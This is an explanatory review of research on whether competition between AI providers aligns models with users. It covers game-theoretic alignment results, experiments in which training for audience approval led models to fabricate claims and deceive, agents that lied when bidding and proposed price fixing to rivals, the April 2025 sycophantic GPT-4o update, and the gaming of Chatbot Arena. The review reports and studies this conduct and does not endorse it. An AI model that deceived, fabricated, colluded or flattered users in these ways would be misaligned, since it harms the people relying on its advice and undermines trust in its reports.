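Suppose half the patients need each drug, and doctors test both models and use the better one. If each model always recommends its own company's drug, neither helps. If the doctors all use A's model, patients get 7 points on average, company A gets 13 and company B gets 7. If B then switches to an honest model, every doctor moves to it, patients get 8 points, and B gets 11.

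The same reasoning rules out every other kind of bad advice. Whatever the doctors prescribe, the two companies' payoffs add up to twice the patients' average plus 6. If patients get less than 8 points, the total is less than 22, so at least one company gets less than 11. That company could get 11 by offering an honest model, so the market isn't in equilibrium. The general proof applies the same argument to the weighted average. If the mix matches the user's interests only to within ε, users can lose up to 2ε, because the error counts once for the equilibrium and once for the honest alternative.

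Collina and colleagues prove three versions of this guarantee, for different kinds of user.

A user who consults every model and draws the right conclusions gets within 2ε of what a perfectly loyal model would provide. This version of the result assumes that a loyal model could teach the user exactly which action is best. Under that assumption, the outcome is the same whichever provider becomes honest, and the proof needs this to add up the providers' incentives.

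A user who tests all the models and then uses only the best one gets the same guarantee without that assumption. Because this user ignores the other models, it makes no difference which provider offers the honest one. This version is probably the closest to how firms buy software, and the drug example uses it.

The remaining version allows for human error. The user truthfully reports their current estimates in every round of the conversation, then chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(λv), where v is the action's estimated value and λ measures how reliably the user picks the better action. With n possible actions, errors in choosing lower the user's expected value by at most ln(n)/λ. The proof assumes that the user's knowledge and the model's overlap, like two noisy readings of the same thermometer, so that each is of some use on its own.

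With two actions, λ = 10 and values between 0 and 1, this last guarantee limits the loss from imperfect choice to 0.07. But the formula requires more than 10²⁵ rounds of conversation to bring the loss from imperfect learning below 0.1 as well. That is a worst-case figure, and real conversations may settle much sooner. Still, the theorem is better evidence that the argument can hold despite some human error than that it works in a conversation of ordinary length.

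### Testing the condition

Collina and colleagues tested how well a mix of AI models can match a user's values when no single model does. They had GPT-4.1-mini rate 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset as an everyday person would, and used these ratings to stand in for the user's values. They then created 100 imperfect copies by rewording the instructions. The best weighted mix of the copies had about 52 percent less squared error than the best single copy.

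For films, they used average MovieLens user ratings and 100 versions of a prompt asking a language model to rate films as an average viewer would. The best weighted mix of the 100 versions cut the squared error by 71 percent when the weights had to add up to 1, and by about 75 percent when they didn't. The weights matter, because a simple average of all 100 did worse than the best single version. They got similar results with more varied characters, such as a utilitarian philosopher, a legal analyst and a fan of action films.

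They also used OpinionQA, which contains Americans' answers to opinion surveys and those of nine language models. The best mix of models again matched individual respondents more closely than the best single model did, and adding models generally improved the match.

These results only partly support the condition. The condition limits the largest error across all actions and states, but the experiments measured average squared error, which can be low even if the mix is badly wrong about a few important cases. Squaring also makes the improvement look bigger, since a 75 percent cut in squared error only halves the typical error. In the ETHICS test, the user and all the providers were the same language model with different instructions.

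Separate simulations tested the game in which users pick one model. Up to six providers started with the advice that suited them best and took turns changing it whenever a change would both win the user and benefit the provider. The user never did worse than the theorem's limit and usually did better. Adding a second provider brought a significant gain in most cases. The 2026 machine-learning conference version of *Emergent Alignment via Competition* adds that competition doesn't always help when the condition fails.

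The simulated users could not send messages, had no information of their own, and knew exactly how good each model was. The experiments therefore test the condition and a simplified game, not competition between real providers for real users.

### Personal models and common models

The first paper covers only the case of one user, or of many who all want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends it to users who want different things. It compares providers that can give each user a personalised model, such as a chatbot that remembers its users, with providers that must offer everyone the same one, such as an open-weight model.

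Their weaker condition requires each provider's interests to split into separate parts, one for each user. If Fⱼᵢ is the part of provider j's interests that concerns user i, then

provider j's value = λⱼ₁Fⱼ₁ + … + λⱼₙFⱼₙ + a constant,

user i's value = w₁ᵢF₁ᵢ + … + wₖᵢFₖᵢ + another constant,

with no negative weights and, in general, a small error in each line. With personalised models, this is enough to protect every user in every equilibrium. If one user were getting bad advice, some provider could gain by offering that user something better without changing what anyone else sees. Only some of the providers have to meet the condition, so a badly biased newcomer doesn't remove the protection.

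A common model can leave everyone uninformed under the same condition. Suppose two investment funds, one run by Ann and the other by Ben, are looking for the one share out of 20 that is about to rise sharply. Buying it is worth 100 points to either fund, staying out of the market is worth 10, and buying the wrong share is worth nothing. Two AI providers know the answer. The first gains 25 points if Ann buys the right share and 75 if Ben stays out. The second gains 25 if Ben buys the right share and 75 if Ann stays out.

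If neither provider reveals anything, a guess is worth only 5 points on average, so both funds stay out and each provider gets 75. A provider with a common model can't tell Ann without also telling Ben. If it told both, it would get only 25, so it says nothing. With personalised models, the first provider tells Ann and the second tells Ben. Both funds get 100 points, and each provider gets 25 instead of 75. Collina and colleagues compare this to an older result in economics, in which firms that can charge each customer a different price compete away their profits.

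A common model can still serve everyone under the stronger condition that each provider's interests are a weighted sum of the users' interests. If a model can reveal everything its provider knows, doing so is then best for both the provider and all users. A common model can also imitate a personalised one by first asking users who they are. Collina and colleagues show that users would have no reason to lie, and that this approach protects them if they lose little by giving up one round of conversation.

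New users can leave existing users worse off when a provider uses the same model for everyone. In one example, a provider fully informs its only user, who gets 1 point. When a second user arrives whom the provider would rather keep ignorant, the provider stops informing anyone, and the first user gets only ⅔ of a point. With personalised models, the original users keep their guarantee no matter who arrives.

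The guarantee for personalised models is still limited, because it compares each user's outcome only with the best advice based on information the relevant providers have in common. If company A alone knows that its drug has a dangerous side effect, the theorem doesn't guarantee that competition will reveal this. Personalisation can also be dangerous without effective competition, because a lone provider can mislead each user in whatever way works best on that person.

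### Groups that are harder to match

Collina and colleagues tested both conditions on OpinionQA, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. They used survey questions from 2017 on gender and health, and from 2021 on the economy and democracy. Adding models improved the match under the weaker condition, but some groups remained harder to match than others.

People who called themselves very conservative were the hardest political group to match in both surveys. The hardest religious group was Protestants in 2017 and agnostics in 2021. In 2021, the hardest income group was people with incomes of $100,000 or more. The typical error for the hardest groups was 5 to 20 percent above the average for all groups of the same kind, which isn't a huge gap. However, the errors for Mormon and Jewish respondents depended heavily on particular models, so these groups could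 lose a good match if one provider left the market.

The stronger condition was harder to meet, with errors 30 to 40 percent larger. Its guarantee also gets much weaker if no provider gives a group much weight. With a single provider, this effect multiplied the error for the worst-served political group by about 7 for the best model and by more than 10,000 for the worst. Adding one or two more models reduced this multiplier by orders of magnitude. These results measure how well the models' answers match people's opinions, but the theorems are about what the companies behind the models want their users to do, which the results don't show.

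### When every provider has the same bias

The biases of the two drug companies cancel out because one company's gain is the other's loss. Now suppose two AI providers each earn 6 points whenever a doctor prescribes any drug, whichever model the doctor used. Sixty percent of patients need a drug. As before, the right decision is worth 8 points to a patient and the wrong one 6.

Both providers now value a prescription 6 points more than the patient does, and so does any weighted average of the two. The best constant can only halve this difference, so ε = 3. The theorem then guarantees patients 8 − 2 × 3 = 2 points. Even the worst possible advice would give them 6, so the guarantee adds nothing. Adding more providers with the same bias wouldn't change this.

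The market can then settle on bad advice. If both models recommend a drug for everyone, patients get 7.2 points on average and each provider gets 13.2. A provider that switched to honest advice would win over every doctor, but its payoff would fall to 8 + 0.6 × 6 = 11.6, so neither has a reason to switch. Honest advice from both would also be an equilibrium, because neither could then mislead doctors on its own. The market alignment condition would have ruled out the bad equilibrium, but without it, either equilibrium can occur.

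This failure depends on the providers not caring whose model the doctors use. If each provider instead counted only the patients of its own users, and each had half of the doctors, both would get 6.6 points from recommending a drug for everyone. A provider that switched to honest advice and won all the doctors would get 11.6. The desire for customers can therefore overcome a bias the providers share, if customers recognise better advice.

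A provider with the opposite bias would also help. An insurer that loses 2 points on every prescription has a bias a third as strong as the other providers', so a weight of ¾ on the insurer and ¼ on one of the others cancels the biases exactly. *A model of expertise* (2001) reaches a similar conclusion about a decision maker who consults two experts in turn. Consulting the second expert always helps if the two have opposing biases, but never if they are biased in the same direction.

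Competition can produce honest advice even when the condition fails. Suppose a third of patients need drug A, a third need drug B and a third need neither, and each of the two original companies still earns 6 points only from its own drug. The average of their interests now favours any drug over none, so the condition fails. But each company would rather see its own drug overprescribed than its rival's. Whenever the advice is bad, at least one company can gain by offering slightly better advice whose remaining errors all favour its own drug. The companies keep improving on each other's advice until it is honest.

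Whether AI providers have different biases is partly an empirical question. Collina and colleagues suggest that the condition could hold because every developer tries to match the user's interests but errs in a different way, so the errors average out. If the errors were independent, their formula implies that about 415 providers would be enough to keep ε at or below 0.1 with 95 percent probability, given ten actions, ten states and values between 0 and 1. Far fewer might be enough with well-chosen weights, but there are only a handful of leading developers.

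Their errors don't look independent, either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. If models had equally large errors with a correlation of 0.78, averaging three of them would reduce the typical error by only about 8 percent, and averaging any number would reduce it by at most 12 percent. Forecasting questions probably make the problem look worse than it is, because even the best possible forecasters would all be wrong about the same surprises.

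On one set of questions with known answers, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent expected by chance. More accurate models tended to share errors even when their companies and designs differed. Shared mistakes don't imply shared interests, since providers with similar training data may still want to promote different products. But the findings are evidence against relying on accidental errors to cancel out.

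### Users who can't tell, and models that change

A company in the drug example turns honest because doctors notice and switch to its model. Suppose instead that doctors can't tell the two models apart, so half of them use each one, and both models recommend their own company's drug. Both companies get 10 points on average. If company B turned honest and no doctor noticed, it would get only 9, because it would sell less of its own drug to the doctors it already has. It would get 7 + 4s points with a share s of the doctors, so it would gain from honesty only if its share rose from a half to more than three quarters. Bad advice can therefore last if doctors are slow to recognise good advice.

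Milgrom and Roberts similarly found, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, that competition between parties who provide verifiable information isn't generally enough to bring out all the relevant information if the decision maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed. Doctors can follow up their patients, but someone who asks a chatbot whether to change careers will never see how the alternative would have turned out. Users may also reward advice that flatters them over advice that helps.

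Having one AI model grade the others only partly solves the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake. A judge is also likely to share any bias that the other models have in common, so it may miss that bias.

The theorems also assume that providers keep to the conversation rules they announce. Collina and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that training a model is expensive and its weights are fixed once it is released. But a provider can change a model's instructions without retraining it, and some, like Cursor, retrain their models very often. If a hospital tested both drug companies' models and signed a year's contract with company A, A could start recommending its own drug to everyone. A's payoff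 would rise from 11 to 13, and B couldn't win the hospital back until the contract ended.

Collina and colleagues accept that models without commitment may become more relevant as AI systems remember more and change over time. *A model of expertise* finds that, without commitment, consulting two experts in turn never reveals the whole truth, even if their biases are opposed. A longer debate in which the experts can rebut each other may reveal it. Users could try something similar by asking a rival model what is wrong with the first model's answer, provided the rival has a reason to object.

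## Language models trained to win over an audience

Competition produced honest advice in the drug example because doctors could tell which model was better. Shoppers, voters and social media users often can't check what they read, so a model that learns from their choices might learn to mislead them. El and Zou, in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this by training language models on the choices of a simulated audience. They report that modest gains in popularity came with much larger increases in deception and other harms. (Moloch is a god who supposedly demanded child sacrifice. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* traces the title to Scott Alexander's 2014 essay on races to the bottom, which took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*.)

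Developers already train models on real audiences' responses. *Marrying Pricing and Advertising with LLMs* (2026) cites one project that rewarded an ad-writing model based on how past advertisements had performed, and another that used click and purchase rates.

### Learning from votes and comments

El and Zou had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source.

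Another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated an audience of 20 characters. Each had a short biography, and the published examples include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. The characters read two versions of a text and picked the product they would buy, the candidate they would vote for or the post they would like.

In the simpler training method, *rejection fine-tuning*, the model writes competing versions of the same text and the characters vote on them. The researchers discard the losing version and train the model on the winner, which makes the model more likely to write in the winning style.

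The other method, *text feedback*, trains the model to produce the winning pitch and also to predict the comments each character writes about the two versions. These comments can explain why a pitch won, which votes alone don't show. Either method takes one or two hours on a single graphics processor, so even a very small firm could afford it.

After training, each model competed against its untrained self. Two equally good models would each win 50 percent of the votes, so a gain of 6 points means that the trained model won 56 percent. GPT-4o then checked the texts for four kinds of harm:

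- *Misrepresentation* means sales practices that US consumer law would probably count as unfair or deceptive.
- *Disinformation* means any number that isn't in the source.
- *Populism* means charged phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken".
- *Unsafe encouragement* means promoting dangerous or illegal acts.

### Gains and harms

The table shows the percentage of texts with each harm. The numbers in brackets are the same model's percentage-point gains in votes from the same training.

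| Harm | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.9 | 1.4 (+0.1) | 1.3 (+0.5) |
| | Llama | 2.3 | 2.4 (+6.3) | 2.6 (+5.9) |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.7 | 7.0 (+2.4) | 7.2 (+3.0) |
| | Llama | 5.1 | 6.4 (+4.2) | 6.4 (+4.9) |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | 26.7 | 30.0 (+2.4) | 29.9 (+3.0) |
| | Llama | 23.0 | 24.4 (+4.2) | 25.0 (+4.9) |
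| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.7 | 4.0 (+5.4) | 4.8 (+7.5) |
| | Llama | 7.8 | 6.6 (+2.8) | 5.5 (+2.4) |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.6 | 1.7 (+5.4) | 1.9 (+7.5) |
| | Llama | 1.0 | 1.2 (+2.8) | 1.4 (+2.4) |

The paper's abstract mixes up some of these results, even in the version listed for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. For sales, it pairs a gain of 6.3 percent with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from Llama models trained with different methods. The model trained with rejection fine-tuning had the 6.3 percent gain and a 5.7 percent rise in misrepresentation, while the one trained with text feedback had the 14.0 percent rise and a gain of 5.9 points.

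The abstract's election figures come from two models trained in different ways. Llama gained 4.9 points with text feedback, but the 22.3 percent rise in disinformation and 12.5 percent rise in populism came from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning. With text feedback, Llama's disinformation rose by 26.2 percent and its populism by 8.5 percent. The social media figures all come from Qwen trained with text feedback. It gained 7.5 points, while its disinformation rose by 188.6 percent and its unsafe encouragement by 16.3 percent.

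Relative increases like these look dramatic because most of the harms were rare to begin with. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57 percent with rejection fine-tuning, from 0.91 to 1.43 percent of pitches, or about five more per thousand. Its disinformation on social media nearly tripled, from about 17 posts per thousand to 48. Llama's disinformation fell by 29 percent with text feedback but was still higher than Qwen's.

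Some of the changes are also too small to distinguish from chance. Llama's 5.7 percent rise in misrepresentation, for example, has a standard deviation of 9.5 percentage points across three runs. A Language Log reader mocked the abstract's decimal places, and the criticism is partly fair.

The definitions of harm are rough too. A social media post that raised a death toll from 78 to 80 counts as disinformation, but an invented quotation without numbers wouldn't. Populist language can accurately reflect a candidate's views. El and Zou found that GPT-4o's verdicts mostly matched human ones on 20 examples for each check. But each sample included only ten harmless texts, too few to measure the rate of false alarms when the harm appears in only 1 or 2 percent of texts.

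### Why the audience preferred the new texts

The extra harmful texts can explain only a small part of the models' competitive success, though El and Zou describe the results as a trade-off between that success and alignment. With text feedback, the share of Llama's pitches that contained misrepresentation rose by 0.3 percentage points. Even if those extra pitches had won all their votes instead of half, they would have added less than 0.2 points to Llama's win rate, which rose by 5.9 points. By the same calculation, Qwen's extra disinformation on social media explains at most 1.6 points of its 7.5-point gain.

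Most of the gain must therefore have come from changes that the checks didn't flag. Some may be harmless improvements in style, and others may be exaggerations too vague to count, such as a promise of "high-quality materials" for a watch case whose description didn't mention quality. If the checks are roughly right, a seller could discard every flagged pitch and keep nearly all of the extra sales. In Qwen's sales pitches, misrepresentation rose by more than half with almost no gain in votes, so even the seller benefited little.

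The human test supports the claim that training makes the texts more appealing. For each of 49 products, El and Zou showed people one description written before training and one written after. The 38 people who passed the attention checks made 925 choices and picked the trained model's description in 520 of them (56 percent), which is very close to Llama's simulated result for text feedback. El and Zou's significance test treats all 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 25 of them, so it probably overstates the certainty.

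But the test provides little evidence about whether false claims win over real people. At Llama's rate, only about one of the 49 new descriptions would have contained a misrepresentation. Nobody had to pay for the product, and nobody found out later whether it matched its description.

El and Zou repeated the training with a second simulated audience. Each member had only a randomly drawn age, sex, education level, income and urban or rural home, rather than a biography. Both models again won more votes in every task. Harm rose in 13 of the 20 combinations of model, method and type of harm, compared with 18 for the first audience.

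With the second audience, on average, misrepresentation rose by 18 percent and populism by 19 percent, election disinformation didn't change, and unsafe encouragement fell by about 6 percent. After rejection fine-tuning, Llama's posts won 5.1 points more votes and contained 25 percent less disinformation. So a model can become more popular without becoming more harmful, and what it learns depends on the audience it is trained to win over.

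### Whether competition is to blame

The experiment never varied the number or strength of competitors. Each text competed against one other, usually another draft by the same model. A shop with no competitors would also want more visitors to buy something, and could train its model the same way. The results are therefore evidence about training for approval, which competition may or may not encourage.

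The audience's interests can also differ from those of the person the model works for. A sales model works for the seller, so a misleading pitch can benefit its user while harming the reader. In the other market models in this report, each provider serves the people who choose it, as chatbots do when they learn from their own users' feedback.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a much larger effect with no competitor. Their models played prosecutors in trials from London's Old Bailey and were rewarded for making a simulated juror more confident of the defendant's guilt. They were allowed to use only the evidence on record. After 100 training steps with a sceptical juror, the average number of fabricated claims per trial rose from about one to more than six. The smaller model raised the juror's confidence by 86 percentage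 points after training, compared with 49 before.

Many of the fabrications may not have been deliberate. When the researchers asked the trained models whether claims the models had invented were true, the models often answered that they were, and they became worse at recognising fabrications as training went on. They made more mistakes when playing the prosecutor than when answering a plain question.

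Training a model to maximize its own profit when bargaining can have a similar effect, even without a rival seller. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that agents learned to deceive in negotiations even though they weren't separately rewarded for it. Their language stayed bland, but they made offers so unfavorable that the other side should have walked away.

Competition could still make matters worse by making the audience harder to persuade. Wei and colleagues found that models trained on a sceptical juror used false information in nearly every trial, while those trained on a neutral juror did so in 73 percent of trials. A shopper with a good alternative may be as hard to persuade as a sceptical juror, but the experiment did not include anyone with an alternative.

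### Agents with real rivals

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two AI agents bid for a contract from a third, which saw their bids but not their true abilities. After a session, a bidder could study what had happened and rewrite its own instructions. When the instructions didn't mention deception, one revision raised GPT-5's win rate from 6 to 48 percent, and the share of its turns that contained deception rose from 64 to 78 percent.

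More lying didn't always help, however. Before any revision, giving bidders permission to lie made them lie more but hardly changed how often they won. Bidders that revised their strategies under instructions to be honest could also do very well, and Gemini won every contract this way. But two of the models, Gemini and Kimi, still made more than five deceptive claims per session under these instructions, compared with fewer than four for agents without such guidance. Ying and colleagues attribute the higher number to greater rhetorical effort, although their measure counts deceptive claims. Their experiment therefore can't show how well a truly honest bidder would do.

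In another simulation, agents spent a year competing for the customers of neighbouring vending machines. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,583 emails between the agents and classified 12.6 percent as misaligned, most of them for containing false statements. The agents' only goal was profit, and nobody had trained them on their success in the simulation. Receiving a misaligned email raised the odds of a misaligned reply by 65 percent, and running low on stock raised them by 58 percent.

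These emails went to rivals, not customers, and some proposed fixing prices. They show agents trying to escape competition as well as to win. Li and colleagues also compared agents working alone with agents facing rivals, but they compared only profit, so the results don't show whether rivalry made the agents less honest.

*MemeEconomy* (2026) compared how models behaved alone and in competition, with mixed results. Mistral Large acknowledged its harmful choices less openly in a tournament than on its own, even when the researchers had told it it was in financial trouble. But the agents that won the tournament, Qwen3-235B and Mistral Small 4, were the ones that behaved safely.

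### Making honesty pay

Telling models to be honest offers little protection against false claims. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) told AI merchants in a simulated marketplace to be truthful but pressured them to win sales or beat a rival. The merchants still invented product features in 63 to 80 percent of listings, depending on the model.

Wei and colleagues tried several remedies during training. They explained which tactics were acceptable and gave the models honest examples to copy, but most of the benefit disappeared once the models were rewarded for persuasion. Teaching models to detect fabrications made them nearly perfect at it but hardly changed how they argued.

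Subtracting points from the reward for each type of misconduct worked better. It cut the number of misaligned tactics per trial by more than half, and combining it with honest examples from a stronger model cut the number by 60 to 72 percent. Coercive language fell more than fabrication did. Models trained with the penalty were also much less persuasive than those trained without it. A firm without competitors might accept this, but a firm whose rivals used no penalty could lose customers to them. This is a more plausible way for competition to cause harm than any El and Zou tested.

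A marketplace can reduce the advantage of lying by making it cost sales later. The mechanism that Yang and colleagues designed relies on customer complaints, since the platform can't check every claim. A merchant's rating falls by

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where r is its current rating on a scale from 0 to 1, D is its complaint rate, τ is an allowance for mistaken complaints, and c and λ set how severe the penalty is. With their values of τ = 0.075 and λ = 3.6, a merchant with a complaint rate of 7 percent loses nothing. At 15 percent, a merchant rated 0.8 loses more than twice as much as one rated 0.2. The penalty is harsher for trusted merchants because their customers are less likely to notice that a claim is false.

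Lower ratings protected customers by reducing liars' sales, but the merchants often failed to connect the lost sales with their lies. Yang and colleagues therefore added a short reminder to reconsider their behaviour whenever their rating fell. The merchants then invented far fewer features, while merchants whose ratings couldn't fall went on lying. The method works only if customers eventually discover enough of the lies to complain, which is more likely with a leaking "waterproof" jacket than with a false claim in a campaign speech.

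Reputation worked better with seller guarantees in another simulated marketplace. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) found that combining the two nearly eliminated deception when sellers faced higher platform fees or heavy debts. The combination was less effective in a price war because thin profit margins made honesty less worthwhile.

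## Chatbots tuned to user approval and attention

People judge a chatbot as they use it, by pressing a thumbs-up button, coming back the next day or moving to a rival. *Sycophancy*, an AI model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, can improve a chatbot's results on all of these measures. El and Zou trained models to win over a simulated audience, but chatbot developers also train on the reactions of real customers. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that training had made too sycophantic, and withdrew it within days.

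### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. The more detailed one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company updates GPT-4o, the model it had changed. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of ideal answers, then uses reinforcement learning, with several reward signals scoring each answer. The signals include whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

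The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in the weight of a signal can have a large effect. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If the ratings have a weight of w, and the main signal has the rest, the scores are

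frank answer: 8 − 3w, flattering answer: 6 + 3w.

At a weight of 30 percent, the frank answer scores 7.1 and the flattering one 6.9. At 40 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8, and training starts to push the model toward flattery.

OpenAI's automated tests of the new model looked good, and the small number of users who got it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the launch process included no test for sycophancy, so OpenAI had only their impressions to weigh against the users' approval. It launched the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

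OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and commits the company to giving long-term satisfaction more weight. OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems of this kind block a launch, even when users in a trial like the model.

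These are the company's own accounts of its mistake, but they include the embarrassing admission that good results with users outweighed experts' doubts. Neither account mentions a competitor. A company with no rivals could have added the same signal and misread the same test, much as the platform in Kleinberg and colleagues' model fails its users while trying to make them happy. Fear of losing customers may have sped up the withdrawal, but embarrassment may have too, since 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week and the worst answers were bound to become public.

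### Do people prefer sycophantic chatbots?

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Other Reddit users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases on average.

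They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers set the chatbot either to endorse the person's behaviour or to disapprove of it. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the sycophantic version felt about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and said they were 13 percent more likely to use it again.

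That result may partly show that people dislike being told off by a chatbot. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version for comparison, because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. They also measured people's intentions rather than their behavior.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots: one that was sycophantic, one that presented several perspectives without taking sides, and one that challenged the user. The sycophantic chatbot was the one that 54.6 percent most wanted to keep talking to. People who chose it were more likely than others to say that their choice understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

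The preference may have a drawback. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with an assigned chatbot every other day. At the end, those with the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they didn't spend less time with other people. The difference is small, and the researchers had labelled the measure exploratory in advance, so the result needs replicating.

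These studies compare sycophancy with neutrality or disapproval, but a company deciding how to tune its next model needs to know whether users want more sycophancy than they already get. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that they don't. Their 1,510 participants made decisions about things like investing, saving and giving money away, often after talking to a chatbot. In some conversations the chatbot was meant to resemble ordinary ChatGPT, and in others it had an added instruction to make people confident in the choice they were leaning towards.

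After each conversation, participants chose whether to have the same chatbot or a different one for a later task. About 65 percent wanted the same one. The extra sycophancy lowered that share by 1.5 percentage points, and people found the chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable. Using the newer GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o raised the share by more than 5 points. The effect of sycophancy is only borderline significant, and the choice took effect for only 1 percent of participants, so most had little reason to think hard about it. But the study would probably have detected an increase in demand large enough to tempt a company to make its chatbot more sycophantic.

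In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared the default version of GPT-5.4-mini with more and less sycophantic versions. They tested how often each version agreed with a user's stated opinion, and how often it was right about common misconceptions after the user pushed back.

| Version | Agreed with the user's opinion | Right after the user pushed back |
|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
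| Default | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Told to put agreement first | 89.5% | 8.7% |

In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the versions, and in another, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. The more sycophantic versions got no better ratings than the default. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed small differences.

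The results are compatible if approval rises with agreeableness up to roughly the level of today's chatbots and then levels off. A provider would gain no approval by flattering users more and would lose some by being more candid. The market would be stable at that level, but this would not be very good for users if chatbots by default give in to pressure as often as the table suggests.

Even so, a sycophantic adviser can be better than none. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, 62 percent of the considerations that the ordinary chatbot raised supported what the user was already inclined to do. Yet talking to it moved people's choices about a fifth of a standard deviation away from their first inclination and made them more accurate on tasks with a right answer. Most of the 249 experts surveyed had predicted that the chatbot would strengthen people's first inclinations. The experiment didn't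 include a chatbot less sycophantic than usual, which might have helped more. Its tasks also gave people less reason to defend themselves than a quarrel with a friend does.

### Flattery that users notice

Some people who complained publicly about ChatGPT stopped trusting it, which suggests that people punish sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed users' online discussions and found that about 1.3 percent reported a loss of trust. Others defended ChatGPT's affirming manner, including one who claimed to be a mental health professional. People who post about a chatbot aren't typical of its users, so the study is better evidence of the range of reactions than of how common each one is.

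People may object to a chatbot's fawning more than to its agreement. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) separates sycophancy into uncritical agreement, fawning and excitement. People trusted chatbots less when the chatbots seemed to fawn, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.34. Excitement went with slightly more trust, and uncritical agreement was almost unrelated to trust. A provider that wanted to keep its customers would therefore have good reason to stop its chatbot from fawning, but much less reason to make it disagree when the user is wrong.

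People may not recognise the agreement as a fault. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called the sycophantic chatbot objective, fair or honest. Warning them may not be enough, either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), modelled on these experiments, found that labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. The doctors in the drug-company example could check the advice they got, but someone told that a quarrel was their sister's fault may never find out that an apology would have worked.

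Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more reasons for the user's initial choice than against it. Sycophancy had risen only slightly since 2024, and not by a statistically significant amount. The leading developers competed hard in those years, so the finding is evidence against the idea that competition makes models more sycophantic. It also shows no sign that competition was reducing sycophancy.

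The measure is rough. About a quarter of the answers contained no recognisable reasons on either side, and the researchers counted these as perfectly balanced, which makes models look more alike. They also gave every model the same instructions to be friendly and brief, but a finished chatbot can behave differently because of its company's own instructions and its memory of a user.

### Competing for votes

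Chatbot Arena, a public website, turns approval into a contest. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site ranks models with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each one a strength π such that model i beats model j with probability

πᵢ ÷ (πᵢ + πⱼ).

It then converts these strengths into scores, so that a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64 percent of the votes between them. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, notes that investors use the scores to evaluate investments worth billions of dollars. A Google model took first place on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on November 20, and another Google model regained first place the next day.

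Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argue that some providers were gaming this contest. They analysed 2 million votes and found that a few large companies had privately tested many versions of a model and could publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with these companies, and they disclose that its models are in the ranking.

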